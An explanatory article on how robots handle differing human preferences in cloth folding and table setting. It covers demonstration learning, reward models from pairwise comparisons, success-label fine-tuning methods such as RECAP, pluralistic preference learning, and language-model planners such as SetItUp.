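# Human preferences in robot cloth folding and table setting

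## Why folding and table setting have no single correct result

Cloth folding and table setting are household chores that roboticists use to test how well a robot handles everyday objects. Folding requires control of soft material, usually with two arms, while table setting requires picking up several objects and placing them in a sensible arrangement. Robots have become fairly good at folding. *FoldNet++* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates above 90% on T-shirts that the robot had never encountered, starting from a crumpled heap. But people disagree about what a folded shirt should look like and how to lay a table, so an owner may still want to redo a chore the robot has finished.

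### One T-shirt, sixteen results

A person folding a plain T-shirt can fold the body across its width in halves or in thirds. The sleeves can go in first, which hides them inside the bundle, or last, which leaves them on the outside. The finished bundle can lie with the collar facing up, so that the front shows, or facing down, and it can be small enough for a drawer or broad enough for a shelf. These four independent two-way choices give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 different bundles, and a household could plausibly use any of them. Adding a third option for the final size would make 24, and adding a fifth two-way choice instead would make 32.

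People have reasons for these choices. In *How do you fold a shirt?*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, one contributor describes disagreeing with their wife about T-shirts. The wife folds them in half, which hides the front of the shirt in the drawer. The contributor folds them the way shops do, which leaves a horizontal crease that the wife dislikes. Both objections are sensible, and no fact about T-shirts would settle the disagreement. Barbany, Colomé and Torras (2025) point out in *BiFold* that people fold even a plain rectangular cloth in different ways: in halves, in thirds, or by joining the corners along either the shorter or the longer edge.

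Setting a table for two involves similar choices. The two places can face each other or share a corner, the napkins can go on the plates or beside them, the forks can lie on the left or together with the knives on the right, and the glasses can stand upright or upside down until the meal. These choices again give sixteen results, without counting the choice of tableware. For a survey of table-setting preferences in *DegustaBot*, Newman, Gupta and colleagues (2024) offered people 25 pictures each of plates, spoons, forks, knives and cups. Picking one of each gives about 9.8 million possible combinations. Positions and angles also vary continuously, since a fork can lie one centimetre from the plate or three, and straight or slightly turned.

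Many results are still wrong to almost everyone, such as a shirt left in a ball or a knife standing in a glass. A single person also rarely accepts all sixteen bundles, since one owner may be content with ten and another with only one.

### End state, manner and order

Some preferences are about the end state, or what a photograph taken afterwards would show, such as the width of the bundle or which side the fork is on. Most of the choices above are of this kind, and they are the easiest to check.

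Preferences about manner concern how the robot does the task, including its speed, how gently it handles things, and whether it smooths the cloth before each fold. For table setting, *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) mentions care with fragile plates and the comfort of people nearby, who would rather not have a knife pointed at them while the robot moves it into place. Manner only sometimes affects the end state. A robot that skips the smoothing will probably produce a more wrinkled shirt, but if a robot swings a knife past a child and then places it correctly, the finished table will not show it.

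Barbany and colleagues note that different series of actions can produce the same folded garment, but the order of steps can still matter. Someone laying a table may want the glasses to go on last, because an arm reaching over them tends to knock them down. Some people also keep to their own order when given another. Barbany and colleagues worked with a collection of folds that volunteers had made in virtual reality. The volunteers were told to fold both sleeves of a long-sleeved shirt and then the trunk, and to fold every other garment in half from side to side and then in half from top to bottom. Several disregarded these instructions, which made the recordings harder to label.

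Checking only the end state misses the other two kinds of preference. Chen and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the shirt ended up neatly folded, with the robot's arm out of the way, within 1,000 control steps. This rule is reasonable for testing whether a robot can fold, but a robot that yanks the shirt around by its collar passes as easily as one that handles it gently.

### Four conditions that go by the name of ambiguity

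"Fold my shirts" is an ambiguous instruction, but the word "ambiguous" covers four different conditions, and each calls for a different response.

| Condition | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| The robot lacks information about what this person wants | Ana always folds in thirds, and the robot arrived yesterday | Find out, by looking in her drawer or by asking |
| People want different things | Ana wants thirds and Ben wants halves | Establish whose shirt it is, or have the two of them agree on a rule |
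| The person has not decided | Ana has a new wardrobe and has never thought about it | Show her examples, choose something easy to undo, and expect her to change her mind |
| The person is indifferent | Ana does not care how her gym shirts lie | Use the quickest fold and do not bother her |

The wrong response from a robot can be worse than none. Learning more about Ana and Ben will not resolve their disagreement, and a compromise between folding in halves and folding in thirds would please neither. Someone who has not decided will answer a question but may invent the answer on the spot, and a robot that stores it as a firm preference will keep acting on it for months. Asking an indifferent person is only a nuisance, but answering questions about every shirt may take the owner more effort than folding them.

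Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, recommend seeking human clarification when a person's intent is ambiguous, and describe a system named KnowNo that requests help when several plans remain plausible. This suits a robot that lacks information, but used alone, it would also make the robot question an owner who has no preference, since several plans remain plausible when all of them are fine. It also doesn't determine whom to ask, because the person who wants the robot is not always the person who judges its work. In a September 2026 Live Science reader poll about household robots, 42% of more than 600 respondents were willing to hand over their chores. One respondent raised this problem in a comment that Live Science used as its headline, *"I doubt my wife would approve of the job the robot did"*.

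The four conditions are also hard to tell apart in recorded data. Suppose a collection holds 100 folded T-shirts, 50 in halves and 50 in thirds. The people who folded them might have firm but different preferences, or they might not care which fold they use. Nobody can say which response is right without knowing who folded each shirt and whether they would have minded the other fold.

### Why a peg is easier than a shirt

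Roboticists have long used tasks whose goal is fixed before anyone's preferences come into it, such as inserting a peg into a hole. A sensor can check whether the peg has reached the required depth, and two observers with opposite tastes would agree on the result. People can still have preferences about how the robot does such a task. For example, one of the simulated tasks that Torne and colleagues used is to place a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, where speed is a preference about how the robot reaches the goal.

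Household goals often lack such a check. Gao and colleagues note that a robot can complete every motion of washing a cup without getting it clean, so cleanliness needs its own observable criterion. "Well folded" and "nicely laid" also need such criteria, and whoever writes them has to favour some preferences over others.

Cloth is harder to describe and predict than a plate. Three numbers describe a plate's place on a table, two for its position and one for its rotation. Cloth, according to Barbany and colleagues, has a nearly infinite number of degrees of freedom, meaning independent ways to move or bend. Even a coarse simulation that represents a shirt by 1,000 points needs 3,000 coordinates. *Unfolding the Literature* (Longhini, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a review of robotic cloth handling, explains that cloth breaks assumptions that much of robotics relies on: that objects are rigid,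 that their motion follows a known model, and that a few numbers capture their state. Pushing a shirt not only moves it, as with a plate, but also changes its shape by an amount that depends on the fabric's stiffness and stretch.

Garments also cover their own parts, tangle, and respond differently after every contact, which *RoboFolDeX* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists among the difficulties of real-world folding. Barbany and colleagues gave their system earlier camera images as well as the current one, because after a fold or two the current image may no longer show which end of a garment is the top. A robot that has lost track of the collar cannot follow a preference for having it face up.

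Wrinkles also come in degrees. *G.O.G* (2024), a study of a two-part gripper for cloth, scored each fold by how well its outline overlapped the desired one, with a penalty for the wrinkle pixels that software detected inside the outline. The penalty varies continuously, with no natural point at which a fold turns from good to bad, so someone has to choose a cutoff. In Chen and colleagues' real-world trials, human experts judged whether each shirt was as tidy as a set of example photographs. Liu and colleagues doubt that a pass or a fail is enough, since robots with similar success rates may differ considerably in how flat their folds are and how long they take.

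The preferred fold can depend on the fabric. Longhini and colleagues note that woven fabrics, such as those in jeans and many shirts, retain creases, while knitted T-shirts resist them. Someone who dislikes the crease left by the shop-style fold would then have more reason to object to it on a woven shirt than on a T-shirt, and could consistently want a different fold for each. Such preferences are also hard to explain to a robot. In *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026) taught robots three preferred folds for each of several garments. They argue that people can often describe what they want done with a rigid object but find the subtleties of folding harder to put into words, and that showing the robot is more natural.

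### How a robot learns a task from demonstrations

A policy is the learned program that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write it as

$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t]$$

The policy takes in the camera images $I_t$ at time $t$, the written instruction $\ell_t$ and measurements $q_t$ of the robot's own body, such as its joint angles. It assigns a probability to each possible $A_t$, a short sequence of upcoming actions. The robot carries out some or all of the chosen sequence, takes new images and repeats. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task.

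Most policies learn from demonstrations, which are recorded examples of the task. Usually a person steers the robot through it while a computer stores the images and the movements. Training then adjusts the policy's internal numbers, $\theta$, to make the recorded actions as probable as possible given the images and instructions that accompanied them. *RL²-VLA* (2026) gives the standard objective, which in the same notation is

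$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(A_t,\,o_t)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid o_t)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of demonstrations. Nothing in this objective refers to a good fold, or to what the owner of the shirt wants. It measures resemblance to the recordings, so the demonstrators' habits become the robot's habits, including any habit of skipping the smoothing.

A robot that learns from demonstrations can go wrong when the demonstrators fold differently. Suppose a shirt is 60 cm wide. Half of the demonstrators fold it in halves, with the first fold line 30 cm from the edge, and the others fold it in thirds, with the line at 20 cm. A simple policy that outputs one movement and is trained to minimise squared error settles on the average and folds at 25 cm, which nobody demonstrated. Gao and colleagues warn of this averaging of incompatible movements. A diffusion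 or flow policy can avoid it. Such a policy refines random noise step by step into a movement, so it can represent several good movements without blending them, and one rollout may fold the shirt in halves and the next in thirds. But unless something in the policy's input distinguishes the two cases, the owner gets one or the other by chance. A common remedy is to fine-tune the policy, which means training it further on a smaller set of data for a particular purpose, such as a few dozen recordings of one household's fold.

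A vision-language-action model is a large policy of this general kind that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Its developers start with a network already trained on images and text from the web, so it can partly interpret an instruction such as "fold the blue shirt" before it is trained on robot data. Kadam and Parsa trace the term to RT-2, a 2023 model.

Longer chores often also need a planner, which breaks an instruction into a list of steps. Given "set the table for two", a planner might issue "put a plate at the left-hand seat", and the policy would turn that line into arm movements. In Google's current system, which Hansen and Xu describe in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, one model talks with people and plans multi-step tasks, and a separate vision-language-action model handles the movement. Google DeepMind (2026) announced the planning model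 in July alongside models that control movement, and says it can plan tasks lasting several minutes. Some models do both jobs in a single network, writing out the next step and producing the movement.

Either the planner or the policy that carries out its steps can fail to reflect a person's preferences. If the planner's list omits smoothing the shirt, the policy may never receive that instruction, even if it could smooth the shirt very well. Even when the list is faultless, the policy may bang the plates down.

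### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Demonstrations take time to record, and many people can recognise a good fold more easily than they can steer two robot arms through one. An alternative is the pairwise comparison: a person watches two rollouts and picks the better. A reward model is a learned function that turns many such judgements into a score for each rollout. The usual link between scores and judgements is the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two rollouts, the probability that a person prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference:

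$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, a prediction that people would choose A about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 0.50, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. The formula uses only the difference, so adding ten points to every rollout's score leaves the predictions the same.

Fitting the model means finding scores that make the recorded judgements probable. For each comparison, training computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty. This widens the gap between two rollouts' scores when people mostly agree on which is better and narrows it when they don't. The developers can then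 train the policy to produce rollouts that score highly.

A single score per rollout does not record why people preferred it. If 73 people in 100 prefer thirds and the other 27 prefer halves, the fitted model scores thirds about one point higher, and a policy that maximises the score folds every shirt in thirds, including the shirts of the 27. If people split evenly, halves and thirds receive equal scores, just as they would if everyone were indifferent and answered at random. Torne and colleagues object to asking which rollout is better overall, because the answer is unclear when one is faster and the other safer.

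### Five views of what the robot should do

Researchers have taken five views of how a robot should handle these differences in preference. It can follow one standard and meet it reliably; rely on general models for the customs that most people share; learn each person's way from examples; keep qualities such as speed and neatness separate, so that someone can choose among them at the time of use; or ask people what they want. The views disagree about whether demonstrations of many folding methods help or hurt a policy, and about what should count as success when several results are acceptable.

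## Choosing one standard and training the robot to meet it

The simplest way to handle this variety is to pick one result. Someone decides what a good fold or a well-laid table looks like, writes it down, and trains the robot until it produces that result nearly every time. The robot never has to choose among the sixteen possible T-shirt bundles, because the people who wrote the specification have already chosen one.

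### The case for a single standard

One advantage of a single standard is consistent training data. If everyone who records demonstrations folds in thirds, the first fold line on a 60 cm shirt is always at 20 cm, and the policy has no 30 cm examples to average in or reproduce at random. *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot trained without such a rule. It learned to fold shorts from 20 hours of recordings by several operators, who differed in details such as where they gripped the cloth. Folding one pair took from 40 to 100 seconds. The team lists this unevenness among the reasons its robot still struggled with crumpled shorts, and suggests that very complex tasks may need a large set of good demonstrations recorded under a single protocol. This is the team's own diagnosis, which it did not test in a controlled comparison. A later section discusses Hugging Face's shirt-folding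 project, which bears on the same question.

A fixed rule also makes success measurable. Suppose a robot folds 100 shirts, 97 of them neatly, and leaves the collar facing up on 50 of the neat ones. Its success rate is 97% if either side may face up and 50% if the collar must face up. Both figures are correct, so a developer who changes the rule from month to month cannot tell whether the robot has improved, and two companies with different rules cannot compare their robots.

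In many workplaces, the customer's preference sets the standard. A hotel that sends out its towels wants them folded to fit its shelves, and the laundry's staff fold them that way however they fold their own at home. A 2026 article in Popular Science describes a two-armed robot that Gobano Robotics, a French start-up, put in an industrial laundry, where it pulled white towels from a heap and folded them for 18 hours. The company says the robot succeeded 99.5% of the time and worked at 68% of a human's throughput.

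Gobano's training method also depends on a settled goal. Its engineers first recorded people folding towels. The system then practised in simulation through reinforcement learning, trial and error guided by a numerical reward, before it moved to the real machine. A computer has to grade a great many simulated folds without human help, so somebody must first define a good fold. The 99.5% figure needs some caution because the article does not explain who judged the folds, or whether it counts as a failure when the robot gets stuck on a towel and puts it back on the pile to try again later.

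### How a success label becomes a movement

A network that outputs joint angles cannot directly use a rule such as "collar up, within 200 seconds", so developers need a way to train the network to follow it. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe one such method, RECAP, in *π*0.6*. The robotics company Physical Intelligence used it to train its vision-language-action model $\pi^*_{0.6}$.

The process starts with people labelling attempts. The robot tries the task many times, and raters judge each attempt on several quality measures, which the developers combine into a single label of success or failure. A simple formula converts the label into a reward for every time step of the attempt:

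$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a success} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

Here $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large constant. A success therefore costs one point per step, and a failure costs far more.

A second network, the value function, then uses the camera images and the instruction to predict the reward still to come. For an attempt that will succeed, that reward is minus the number of steps remaining. A crumpled shirt gets a low value, and a shirt that needs one more fold gets a value near zero. Nobody has to grade individual movements, because the network learns from many labelled attempts which situations tend to lead to success, and how soon.

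The value function makes it possible to judge a short stretch of movement by whether it brought success closer than expected. This quantity is the advantage:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

$V(o_t)$ is the predicted value at step $t$, and $N$ is 50 steps, or about one second of movement. Suppose the prediction is 600 steps remaining, and 50 steps later it is 530. The advantage is −50 − 530 + 600 = +20, because the robot did 70 steps' worth of work in 50. If the robot fumbles the sleeve and the later prediction is 580 instead, the advantage is −50 − 580 + 600 = −30.

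The last stage trains the policy on all the data, good and bad, with one extra piece of text in the input. Movements whose advantage exceeds a threshold carry the text "Advantage: positive", and the rest carry "Advantage: negative". If $I_t$ stands for this text, the training objective is almost the same as for ordinary imitation:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(A_t,\,o_t,\,I_t)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid o_t, I_t)\right]$$

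In this formula, $A_t$ is the sequence of actions, as in the previous section. The policy learns both kinds of movement. When the robot is in use, its input always contains "Advantage: positive", so it produces the kind of movement that went better than expected. The developers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from each round of practice counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, which the robot already folded reliably but slowly, they raised the threshold so that only about 10% did.

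In the T-shirt and shorts task, the robot succeeded if it folded one item and stacked it in the top right corner of the table within 200 seconds. The choice of corner is arbitrary, which is fine as long as every rater applies the same rule. After one round of 300 attempts, the success rate passed 90%, and after a second round the robot made about 50% more successful folds per hour than it had at the start. In a harder version with 11 kinds of laundry, which the team scored on button-up shirts, practice more than doubled successful folds per hour and roughly halved the failures.

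The robot takes 50 steps a second, so under this reward a fold that passes after 60 seconds loses about 3,000 points and one that passes after 90 seconds loses about 4,500. The faster fold scores better even if the slower one is much neater. Because only speed affects the score among folds that pass, whoever writes the standard has to include anything the customer cares about in the success label.

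### Teaching a robot to leave the collar up

Amin and colleagues also tested whether RECAP could stop their policy from sometimes folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. They laid a single orange T-shirt flat in a position from which the policy often failed. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot folded the shirt correctly within 200 seconds, with the collar centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the policy succeeded 97% of the time.

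This is close to an ideal case for the one-standard view, because the robot's behaviour changed to match a clause added to the definition of success. However, the test covers only one shirt in one starting position, and the paper is inconsistent about how the robot learned. According to the main text, it learned by trial and error, without human corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes in the data for this test, alongside about 1,000 autonomous ones. The 97% is good evidence that a robot can learn the collar rule, but weaker evidence that success labels are enough to teach it.

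### Writing the manner of work into the reward

A label at the end of an attempt leaves the manner of the work mostly open. Developers who want to control it can write further rules into the reward. For a T-shirt-folding task, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ALOE*, penalise the robot if it:

- closes its gripper on nothing, or picks up several layers of cloth at once
- shakes the garment repeatedly
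- starts folding before it has flattened the garment, or flattens it again partway through
- hits the table or runs out of time.

The penalty equals the average length of an attempt, counted in steps. RECAP's value function rates the robot's situation, while ALOE's rates a specific sequence of movements in that situation, which makes it easier to identify a bad grasp. Imitating 150 demonstrations gave a 15% success rate on laundry, and ALOE raised this to 58.7%. A comparison method that rated only situations reached 52.2%. With 60 trials per method, the standard error is about six percentage points, so ALOE clearly improved on imitation, but its lead over the comparison method could be due to chance.

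Even practical penalties like these can depend on taste. Almost anyone would call it a mistake to start folding a crumpled shirt, but many people shake out a shirt to remove wrinkles, and some like to smooth the cloth again before each fold. The rule against flattening a garment partway through makes sense for a robot that tends to undo its own work. Applied strictly, though, it would also penalize the extra smoothing that a careful owner might want.

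In SARM2, Chen and colleagues put their preferences into the reward by labelling recordings. Their reward model estimates how far a task has progressed at each moment, so the robot can receive credit throughout the task. To adapt the model to the robot's own behaviour, people divided about 100 rollouts into segments and marked each segment as fast progress, slow progress, adjustment or mistake. The labelling took two to three hours per task, and the robot then practised without further labels.

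In one of their tasks, one arm holds a small whiteboard while the other wipes it clean. The early policy sometimes held the board by the lower bar of its stand, so the board tilted and sprang back with every stroke. The team writes that this was not strictly a mistake, since the board still got cleaner. But they disliked the grasp because it was slow and could topple the board, so they marked those segments as adjustment, with zero reward. After practice, the policy no longer used that grasp. A household could object for similar reasons to how a robot holds a shirt or a wine glass, even when the final result is fine.

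The same method worked well on shorts. When the shorts started flat, the robot succeeded in 7 of 12 attempts before practice and all 12 after three rounds. When they started crumpled, its successes rose from 4 of 12 to 8. When the team rewarded only the final outcome, successes on crumpled shorts fell from 4 of 12 to 2. Flattening can take around three minutes, and a single reward at the end gave the robot too little information about which of its many tugs had helped.

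Chen and colleagues also trained the SARM2 reward model on setting a dinner table, but did not train a robot policy for it. In their task description, the robot spreads a tablecloth, puts a plate in the centre, places a glass, and then arranges a knife and fork. Someone else might want the glass placed last to avoid knocking it over. A reward model trained on recordings that follow the original order would probably score that person's method lower, even though the finished tables could look identical.

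### Learning the standard from an expert's ratings

Hand-written rules cover only what their authors thought of, and some qualities are easier to recognise than to define. A peel can be slightly too thick or uneven, for example, much as a fold can be slightly wrinkled. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) set out to teach a robot an expert's idea of a good peel using ratings.

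The ratings came in two forms. For each short segment of a stroke, the expert assigned the peel to one of six thickness categories, judging by eye from the robot's wrist cameras. The expert also gave each whole stroke a score from 0 to 9, which covered qualities that only show over a longer stretch, such as smoothness and continuity. The team converted both into numbers between 0 and 1 and combined them:

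$$r = \alpha\, R_{\text{thickness}} + (1-\alpha)\, R_{\text{overall}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ was 0.85 for apples and 0.75 for potatoes. If an apple segment has the ideal thickness (1.0) but belongs to a short, thin peel with an overall score of 5, scaled to 0.5, its reward is 0.85 × 1.0 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.925. A segment that is too thick gets zero reward, however good the rest of the stroke is.

A reward model learned to predict these numbers. On recordings it had not been trained on, it ranked more than 90% of pairs in the same order as the expert. The team then kept the original policy fixed and trained a small second network to add corrections to its movements, giving more weight to the recorded moments with the highest rewards. They counted a peel as a success if its overall score was above 3.

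| Training | Apples: success rate and average score | Potatoes: success rate and average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 60%, 3.8 | 80%, 5.9 |
| Thickness ratings only | 40%, 3.8 | 60%, 4.0 |
| Overall ratings only | 0%, 1.4 | 60%, 4.4 |
| Both kinds of rating | 100%, 7.1 | 100%, 7.3 |

Each figure comes from only five trials, and five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%. The rise in average scores is more informative than the success rates, because even a short, thick peel scores 4 and counts as a success. Combining the two kinds of ratings seems to matter, since using either kind alone never improved the robot's performance and mostly made it worse.

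The scoring guide also contains choices that another cook might reject. A thin peel of medium length scores 8, while a long, thick one scores 7. This ranking suits someone who wants to waste little of the apple better than someone who wants to finish in a few long strokes. Lin and colleagues say that they align the robot with one fixed idea of quality and do not try to model differences between users. They leave disagreement between annotators as an open problem.

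### What pooled ratings hide

A company that sells folding robots will probably want ratings from more than one person. It could collect pairwise comparisons from many people and fit a single reward model to all of them. Suppose 100 raters each compare a shirt folded in thirds with one folded in halves, and 60 prefer thirds. Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the difference in scores, $d$, gives

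$$d = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

With the 73-to-27 split from the previous section, a policy that maximises the score folds in thirds for everyone, including the minority who don't prefer it. The score gap would be only 0.04 if 51 raters favoured thirds and 2.94 if 95 did, but the robot would behave the same way in all three cases.

Mixing the two folds at random does not help. Developers often train a policy to balance a high score against staying close to its earlier behaviour. If the earlier policy folded half of its shirts each way, one standard version of this balance would produce thirds 60% of the time and halves 40% of the time, regardless of the owner. A randomly chosen owner would then have a 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% chance of getting the preferred fold, compared with 60% if the robot always folded in thirds. If the robot has to treat everyone alike, the majority's fold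 is the best choice, which is a fair defence of using one standard. But the robot may not have to treat everyone alike, and the pooled scores don't show how much it could gain by distinguishing between people.

Pooling several choices at once can even produce a fold that is nobody's favourite. Suppose the raters form three equal groups:

| | Body | Collar | Sleeves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | thirds | up | outside |
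| Group B | thirds | down | inside |
| Group C | halves | up | inside |
| Majority on each choice | thirds | up | inside |

A reward model that scores each feature separately and adds up the results will give the bottom row the highest score. That row gives every group two of the three features it prefers. This may be an acceptable compromise, but if people refold any shirt that has even one feature wrong, every group will refold every shirt.

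A more serious problem is that ratings, like recorded folds, can look the same even when people's preferences differ. The 60 votes could come from 60 people who firmly want thirds, or from 100 people who lean slightly toward thirds and each choose them about 60% of the time. The company could distinguish these cases by asking each person twice, because firm raters would always repeat their answers, while inconsistent ones would do so only about 52% of the time. This works only if the company records who gave each answer.

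Researchers call such missing information hidden context. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) explain that the usual methods assume a single reward and treat disagreement as noise. They credit Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) with studying preference learning when the reward model has no data on the rater's identity or other influences on the answers. That work was mainly meant to detect and describe hidden context. Kalra and colleagues try to go further by producing behaviour that suits each person, even when the original ratings are anonymous.

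Their method represents each rollout as a list of numbers. For every comparison, it subtracts the rejected rollout's numbers from the preferred one's. Principal component analysis then finds the main directions in which these differences vary. For folded shirts, one direction might run from narrow bundles to broad ones. When a new user compares some pairs of rollouts, the method gives more weight to the directions that best predict the user's choices. The weighted directions form a personal reward, which developers can use to train a policy for that user.

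In principle, this answers the objection, because an anonymous pool of ratings can still serve people who disagree. The results are mixed, and they come from simulated robots and simulated users who each wanted exactly one thing. In a kitchen with two possible tasks, opening a microwave or moving a kettle, the method predicted new users' choices 90% of the time, while a single pooled reward did no better than chance. But the resulting policies did what the user wanted only 33% of the time, compared with 27% for the pooled reward. With four possible tasks, the figures were 5% and 0%. When the method had the original raters' identities, its success rates rose to 83% with two tasks and 66% with four. A company that collects ratings of folded shirts would therefore benefit from recording, with consent, which ratings came from the same person.

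Disagreement can also arise because raters weigh speed, neatness and care differently, and a later section considers keeping separate scores for such qualities.

### Can the owner change the default later?

Defenders of a single standard can reply more simply that the company can ship a robot that folds in thirds and let people change it. A default is useful to people who are indifferent or undecided, and it gives everyone else something specific to object to. The collar test gives this some support, and Amin and colleagues present it as evidence that their method can change a policy's behaviour with relatively little data.

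That amount of data is small for a robotics company but not for a household. Two rounds of 600 attempts, at up to 200 seconds each, take up to 67 hours. Someone also has to lay out the shirt before each attempt and judge the result. No owner would do this just to get the collar facing up. The company could do it once and offer "collar up" as a setting. That would work for the most common requests but not for every combination of preferences, since even the simple T-shirt has sixteen.

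The reply is also hard to reconcile with the argument for consistent training data. RECAP can only reinforce behaviour that occurs, and Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their robot explores little, relying on random variation in its own movements and on people stepping in to show it something new. A policy that often fails to leave the collar up presumably still succeeds sometimes, and RECAP can reinforce those successes. But a policy that has seen only folds in thirds may never fold a shirt in halves by chance. If it never does, raters who changed the definition of success would have no successes to label, and somebody would have to demonstrate the new fold.

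Developers can reduce this problem by applying the standard late in training. Physical Intelligence first trained its model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, then specialised it for laundry. In each round of practice, the company restarted from that broad model and fine-tuned it on all the laundry data collected so far. If the broad model was trained on many ways to fold, a company can start from it again when a customer wants a different fold.

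## Relying on general models to supply customs and unstated steps

No company writing a standard for its robots would list every custom people follow when they lay a table, such as putting the plates the right way up. Some researchers therefore want robots to draw on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, and vision-language models, which also learn from images. These models can supply customs that neither the owner nor the robot's developers have spelled out.

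### The case for general models

A general model can learn household customs from etiquette guides, recipes, laundry tips, and photographs of laid tables and folded clothes. It can then work out where forks usually go, so an owner can say "set the table for dinner" without explaining how. A robot can use this knowledge before it has watched anyone in the house, and for occasions not covered by any company's standard, such as a ramen supper with a toddler.

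Earlier planners had to learn basic facts about a chore from demonstrations. In *Transformers are Adaptable Task Planners*, Jain, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained a planner from scratch to load a simulated dishwasher. With seven kinds of dish and a choice of which rack to fill first, they counted 2 × 7! = 10,080 possible preferences. They trained the planner on seven preferences, with 80 demonstrations each, then showed it a single demonstration of the preference it should follow. On a packing score from 0 to 1, where following the wrong preference earns zero, it reached 0.62 for preferences it had trained on and 0.54 for new ones. It could distinguish between two people who fill the racks identically but in a different order. But it identified a mug only by the size of the box that would enclose it, so it had no general knowledge of dishes to use.

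In *LLM-GROP* (2025), a language model proposes that the fork goes to the left of the plate and the knife to the right, and a mobile robot then sets the table. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints*, noticed that the language model in their tidying system already reflected many common preferences, so they had to pick unusual ones to test whether the system could learn anything new. Their model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which dates from 2023, so language models have had this much knowledge of custom since at least then.

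### Turning a sentence into relations between objects

Xu, Mao and colleagues developed SetItUp, one of the most detailed systems of this kind, in *Set It Up!* (2024) and extended it in a journal version, *Set It Up* (August 2025). SetItUp takes an instruction and a list of objects, each with a name and a rectangular outline, and outputs a position and an angle for each object. Other software handles the arm movements.

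The two connect through a vocabulary of 48 spatial relations (24 in the 2024 version), such as "left of", "on top of" and "near the front edge". Each relation has a geometric test. For example, a fork is left of a plate if the fork's right edge is close enough to the plate's left edge and the two overlap substantially in the other direction.

For each kind of task, a person describes in structured English how to do it. The language model GPT-4 turns this description into the outline of a computer program, fills in the functions one at a time, and checks each against five example tables. If a description puts the seasoning on "the side" of the table, but every example with seasoning has it on the right, the checking step would change the description to "the right side". The users may prefer the right side, or the placement may be a coincidence in a handful of examples.

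Given the instruction "a Chinese-style table for two", the finished program works as follows:

1. It queries the language model for the number of diners, the dining style, any seating requests and any special needs. If there are no requests, it seats the two diners opposite each other.
2. It divides the objects into each diner's own tableware and the dishes they share.
3. For each diner, it applies the rule for a Chinese setting: a small plate in front of the seat, a rice bowl on the plate, and chopsticks, a spoon and a glass in a row to the right.
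4. It places the shared dishes along the middle of the table.

The result is a list of relations, which for the diner at the near edge includes near-front-edge(small plate), on-top-of(rice bowl, small plate), right-of(chopsticks, small plate) and right-of(spoon, chopsticks). The program swaps left and right for the diner opposite, whose right is on the camera's left.

### Turning relations into positions

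A separate diffusion model for each relation then helps to find the positions. Like the diffusion policies described earlier, these models refine random noise, but into object positions instead of movements. Each one learns its relation from computer-generated examples. To satisfy many relations at once, SetItUp adds up their corrections:

$$p' = p - C_t \sum_{R} \epsilon_R(p, g, t) + D_t\,\xi$$

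Here $p$ stands for the current positions and angles, $g$ for the objects' shapes, and $\epsilon_R$ for the noise that the model for relation $R$ detects at noise level $t$. $C_t$ sets the step size, and $D_t\,\xi$ adds a little fresh randomness. Suppose a plate must go in the centre of the table and to the left of a knife. If the correction for the first relation is 4 cm to the right and the correction for the second is 1 cm to the left, the combined correction is 3 cm to the right, before scaling and noise. SetItUp makes 20 such updates at each noise level.

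This method lets SetItUp handle combinations of relations that no training example contained. On crowded tables, the corrections can conflict and leave two objects slightly overlapping, which accounts for many of the remaining failures.

### Who supplied the customs

Xu, Mao and colleagues tested SetItUp on 15 new dining tables. They measured how many objects lay fully on the table without colliding, and how many functional relations the layout satisfied, such as keeping cutlery within the diner's reach. Fifteen graduate students also scored rendered images from 1 to 3 for function and from 1 to 2 for looks.

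| Method | Objects placed safely | Functional relations satisfied | Students' score for function | Students' score for looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 63.1% | 40.7% | 1.83 | 1.89 |
| Language model with the written description | 82.1% | 67.7% | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| One diffusion model for everything | 22.7% | 21.8% | 1.13 | 1.20 |
| SetItUp | 94.0% | 89.1% | 2.86 | 1.87 |

The language model alone produced tables that looked tidy but often didn't work for the diners. Adding the written description raised the share of satisfied relations from 41% to 68%, so people had supplied much of the custom. All 15 test tables used Western, Chinese or ramen tableware, and the description contains rules for all three. The program can use the language model to propose layouts for other styles, but these tests never required it to.

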